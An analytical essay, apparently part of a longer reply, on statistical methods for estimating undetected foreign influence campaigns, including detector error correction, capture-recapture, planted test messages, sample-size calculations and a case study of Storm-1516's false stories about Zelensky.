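This reply doesn't show that any such campaign exists. Investigators would find mostly poor work whether or not better work was hidden, so finding poor work should hardly change anyone's mind. People who treat a lack of evidence as proof of clever concealment can never be proved wrong. Belogolova and others, quoted in *State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026), warn that a fixation on foreign disinformation can itself foster a "conspiratorial outlook".

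A campaign can hide who runs it, but votes, sales or opinion polls should change if it changes a lot of minds. Concealment can therefore explain the lack of visible effects only if the effects are small or too mixed up with other causes to trace. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) writes that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but leaves open whether those campaigns influence public opinion.

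### Evidence that doesn't depend on a campaign's mistakes

Leaks, seized documents and defectors can expose a campaign however well its messages are made. A company's leaked client list would support the sceptics if investigators already knew most of the campaigns it revealed, and would count against them if most were new and had large, genuine audiences.

Leaks have not yet shown how much manipulation goes unseen. Leaked papers from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe an AI system that profiles users and tailors messages to them on a large scale. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy have seen no compelling evidence of a campaign like this. Perhaps GoLaxy exaggerated to impress customers, or perhaps nobody has recognised its work. A platform could find out if it had a list of the accounts GoLaxy ran.

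Lyndell (2026), in *Putin's "Doppelgängers"*, reports from inside a Russian network known for imitating real news websites and connects part of it to Foreign Ministry officials and Security Council staff. Such reporting can reveal who runs a campaign and what they want. But Doppelgänger was already notorious, so we can't use the investigation to estimate how many campaigns remain unknown.

Sudden disruptions can also be informative. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* examines viral claims that strikes on data centres of Yandex, a Russian internet company, had silenced Russian bots supporting Germany's AfD, Britain's Reform UK and the American MAGA movement. Graphika's analysts found no notable decline in such support. A sharp drop would have been good evidence of hidden automated accounts, but its absence is weaker evidence against them because operators may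 run their accounts from somewhere else.

### Correcting a flagged share for errors

Some methods produce an actual estimate of what detectors miss. The examples about kettles and numbered campaigns below are illustrations with invented figures.

Suppose a detector flags 12% of the reviews on a shopping website. It catches 80% of manipulative reviews and wrongly flags 10% of innocent ones. The flagged reviews are a mixture of both:

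flagged share = detection rate × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Rearranging this gives:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The estimated share of manipulative reviews is (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 3%. Of every 1,000 reviews, about 29 are manipulative, and the detector flags 23 of them. It also flags 97 of the other 971.

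Small errors in the rates make a large difference to the estimate, which falls to 1.4% if the false-positive rate is 11%. The detection rate matters even more if manipulators refine their reviews. A detector that catches 80% of crude manipulation might catch only 20% of the refined kind. If all the manipulation on the website were refined, the same 12% would then imply a prevalence of 20%.

In a study of disinformation datasets, Macko and colleagues ran two detectors of machine-written text on social media posts that professional fact-checkers had examined. Using only the most confident results, they flagged 0.93% of posts from 2021 and 1.85% from 2023. At least 93% of the detectors' flags were correct in tests, so the researchers conclude that machines wrote or modified at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts.

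But machines had written between 50% and 89% of the texts in those tests. If 2% of posts were machine-written, precision would be about 49% at the error rates from the test on social media posts. The formula above avoids this mistake, but its result depends on which test the error rates come from.

| Test | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Estimate for 2021 | Estimate for 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
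| GenAI (many kinds of text) | 0.25% | 51.9% | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| MultiSocial (social media) | 1.08% | 49.9% | Below zero | 1.6% |
| MULTITuDE (news) | 0.93% | 74.4% | 0% | 1.3% |
| MIX (many kinds of text) | 4.76% | 69.2% | Below zero | Below zero |
| SemEval (essays and news) | 5.79% | 98.5% | Below zero | Below zero |

A negative share is impossible, so the false-positive rates in those rows must be too high for the real posts.

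The increase between the two years is easier to estimate than the share in either year. If the false-positive rate stayed the same, subtracting one year from the other cancels most of the false flags. The flagged share rose by 0.92 points. Dividing that by the detection rate minus the false-positive rate gives a true rise of 1.0 to 1.9 points across the five tests. Machine-written text probably became more common in these posts after ChatGPT's release, although its share was still small.

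Macko and colleagues say that their results don't indicate much heavier use of language models for disinformation than for legitimate writing. In a set of English articles about American elections from 2023, the detectors flagged 3.27% of fake articles and 2.61% of real ones. Their data ends in 2024, and use of AI has grown a great deal since then. Even a perfect count would cover only the posts that fact-checkers had noticed and chosen to check.

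### Comparing what two teams find

Suppose two teams search for influence operations separately. One finds 40 campaigns, the other finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's campaigns, so it presumably finds about half of all campaigns. Its 50 would then be half of the total:

total = 40 × 50 / 20 = 100

Together, the teams know of 70 different campaigns, so about 30 remain unseen. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

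The calculation assumes that every campaign is equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. If another 200 campaigns are too stealthy for either team to find, the lists don't change and the estimate is still 100, although the true total is 300. Adding a third team wouldn't help much if it looked for the same clues.

Sharing tips also makes the estimate too low. Anthropic and OpenAI both open investigations after tips from others, and two teams that do this will find more of the same campaigns than they would by chance. Suppose the second team found 10 of the shared campaigns only because the first team told it about them. Without those 10, the second team found 40 campaigns, 10 of which the first team also found, and the estimate rises to 40 × 40 / 10, or 160.

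Specialisation has the opposite effect. If one team studies only Russian campaigns and another studies only Chinese ones, their lists won't overlap and the formula can't give a total. The teams must also agree on what counts as one campaign. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy mention that the Chinese operation Spamouflage is also known as Dragonbridge. If two lists use different names for the same campaign and nobody matches them, the overlap looks too small and the estimate comes out too high.

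The result is better treated as an estimate of how many campaigns the teams' current methods could find. It would be more informative if the teams relied on very different evidence, such as prompts for one and leaked payments for the other, because a campaign that hides well from one team might not hide well from the other.

### Planting harmless test messages

A platform can measure its detection rate directly by testing its moderators on messages it wrote itself. Suppose a shopping website writes 200 manipulative reviews of a kettle that doesn't exist and mixes them into its moderators' work without identifying them. Shoppers never see these reviews. If the moderators catch 60, the detection rate is 30%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points.

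If the moderators also caught 90 real manipulative reviews that month, the total was probably about 90 / 0.30, or 300, so they missed about 210. The margin of error on the detection rate puts the total between roughly 250 and 380.

This works only if the planted reviews are as hard to spot as real manipulation. If the website's staff write clumsy ones, the moderators' detection rate will look too high and the estimated total will be too low. The staff also can't copy a trick that nobody has discovered. It would therefore make sense to report a separate detection rate for each kind of manipulation, and to plant some reviews by outside writers who don't know what the moderators look for.

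A test of moderators also leaves out readers, who might report a review that moderators passed. Testing readers without their knowledge means deceiving them, as the University of Zurich's experiment on r/ChangeMyView did without permission. Nobody on the forum caught the experiment, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often such manipulation goes undetected.

Linch argues that the experiment's lies make it more realistic, because real manipulators lie too. That may be true, but it doesn't excuse the lies. A platform could instead recruit volunteers and tell them that their feeds will contain some test messages over the next few months. The volunteers would be more alert than usual, so the test would probably overestimate how much ordinary readers notice.

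### Measuring the effect on an audience

Another approach is to look for the effects of manipulation without first finding the messages. But small effects require very large studies. A common formula for comparing two groups is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / shift)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. Suppose a campaign moves beliefs by one point on a scale from 0 to 100, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 25. The study then needs 2 × 7.84 × 625 = 9,800 people per group.

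A study would need only about 150 people per group to detect an eight-point shift, similar to what AI has achieved in laboratory conversations. A study with 1,000 per group could reliably detect shifts of about three points or more, so finding nothing wouldn't rule out a one-point shift. If a message shifted the people who saw it by one point, but only one in ten of the exposed group saw it, the average shift would be a tenth of a point, and the study would need 980,000 people per group to detect it.

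Researchers can reduce these numbers by asking the same people before and after. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.8 and the analysis adjusts for the first answer, about 3,500 people per group are enough to detect a one-point shift.

A real campaign doesn't provide a control group. Warren and colleagues point out that comparing people who saw its posts with people who didn't can be badly misleading, because the second group may hear the same story from someone else. Suppose 5% of shoppers believe that plastic kettles are dangerous before a campaign starts. Afterwards, 30% of those who saw its posts believe it, and so do 25% of those who only heard about it from friends. The difference between the groups is only five points, although belief has risen by at least 20 points in both.

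Comparing an operation's work before and after it adopts AI can partly replace a control group. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a state-backed site that allows this comparison. We learn more about AI's contribution this way than by comparing fake websites with real newspapers. But other things can change at the same time, and researchers can only study sites that somebody has already found.

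### Storm-1516's stories about Zelensky

Warren and colleagues also used timing to study how false stories affect public attention. Between July 2023 and December 2024, Storm-1516 released 11 stories about luxuries that Volodymyr Zelensky or his wife, Olena Zelenska, had supposedly bought, including yachts, a Bugatti and Cartier jewellery. The stories implied that the couple had spent Western aid on themselves.

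These stories were unusually easy to trace. In an interview, Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026), Linvill explains that nobody had mentioned Cartier in connection with Zelensky before, and that nobody could discuss the story without using the word. For each story, the team calculated the share of X posts about the couple that contained its keywords, and compared the four weeks before its release with the weeks after. They did the same with Google searches.

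| Share containing a story's keywords | Before release | First week | Second week | Third week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on X about the couple | Under 0.1% | 7.5% | 1% | – |
| Google searches about Zelensky | About zero | Over 5% | 2.5% | Just under 1% |

X carried about 75,000 posts a day about the couple on average, so 7.5% would be roughly 39,000 posts in a week.

The stories might have replaced other accusations against Zelensky. To test this, the team had GPT-4o mini read a random sample of 40,000 posts and mark those that implied he was corrupt. The marked share rose from 10% before a story's release to about 17% in the week it came out. The real rise was probably larger, because the model missed many such posts. In a check against human readers on 299 posts, it caught only 58% of those that implied corruption, often because it didn't have access to a picture or an earlier message.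 If its error rates stayed the same from week to week, a 7-point rise in marked posts means a true rise of about 12 points.

None of this measures whether people believed the stories. The keyword counts include posts by people who mocked the stories and by the campaign's own paid influencers. Someone who searches for "Zelensky Bugatti" may be checking whether the story is true. Other news could also have raised the subject of corruption in the same week, though this is unlikely to have happened on the right date for all 11 stories.

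Warren and colleagues argue that a campaign may not need to change beliefs. They cite research on Twitter which found that legislators tended to follow the subjects their supporters were discussing. If a politician sees thousands of posts about Zelensky's yachts, he may conclude that his voters are turning against aid to Ukraine, even if few have changed their minds. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance repeated one of the group's stories. A survey of ordinary voters would not detect any influence on Vance.

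Engagement figures can miss indirect effects too. In the episode that the Council on Foreign Relations described, chatbots repeated the false accusation against James Talarico in answers that didn't add any likes or shares to the original video. Analysts also disagree about how to read the figures that do exist. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe engagement with CopyCop's posts as minimal, but report that VIGINUM, the French agency, considered the operation highly visible.

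The results for Storm-1516 are good evidence that exposed campaigns can have a considerable effect. They are much weaker evidence about AI, because the stories seem to have spread mainly through people. VIGINUM examined 77 of the group's stories and found that paid influencers with large followings did most of the spreading, without widespread use of bots or coordinated fake accounts. A search for fake accounts could easily miss such a campaign.

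The study also began with stories that investigators had already attributed to Storm-1516, and it used only 11 of at least 65 from that period. A story that accused Zelensky of corruption in general terms, without an unusual word such as "Bugatti", would be much harder to separate from ordinary political argument. An unknown campaign that spread such a story might have the same effect, and researchers wouldn't know which week to examine.
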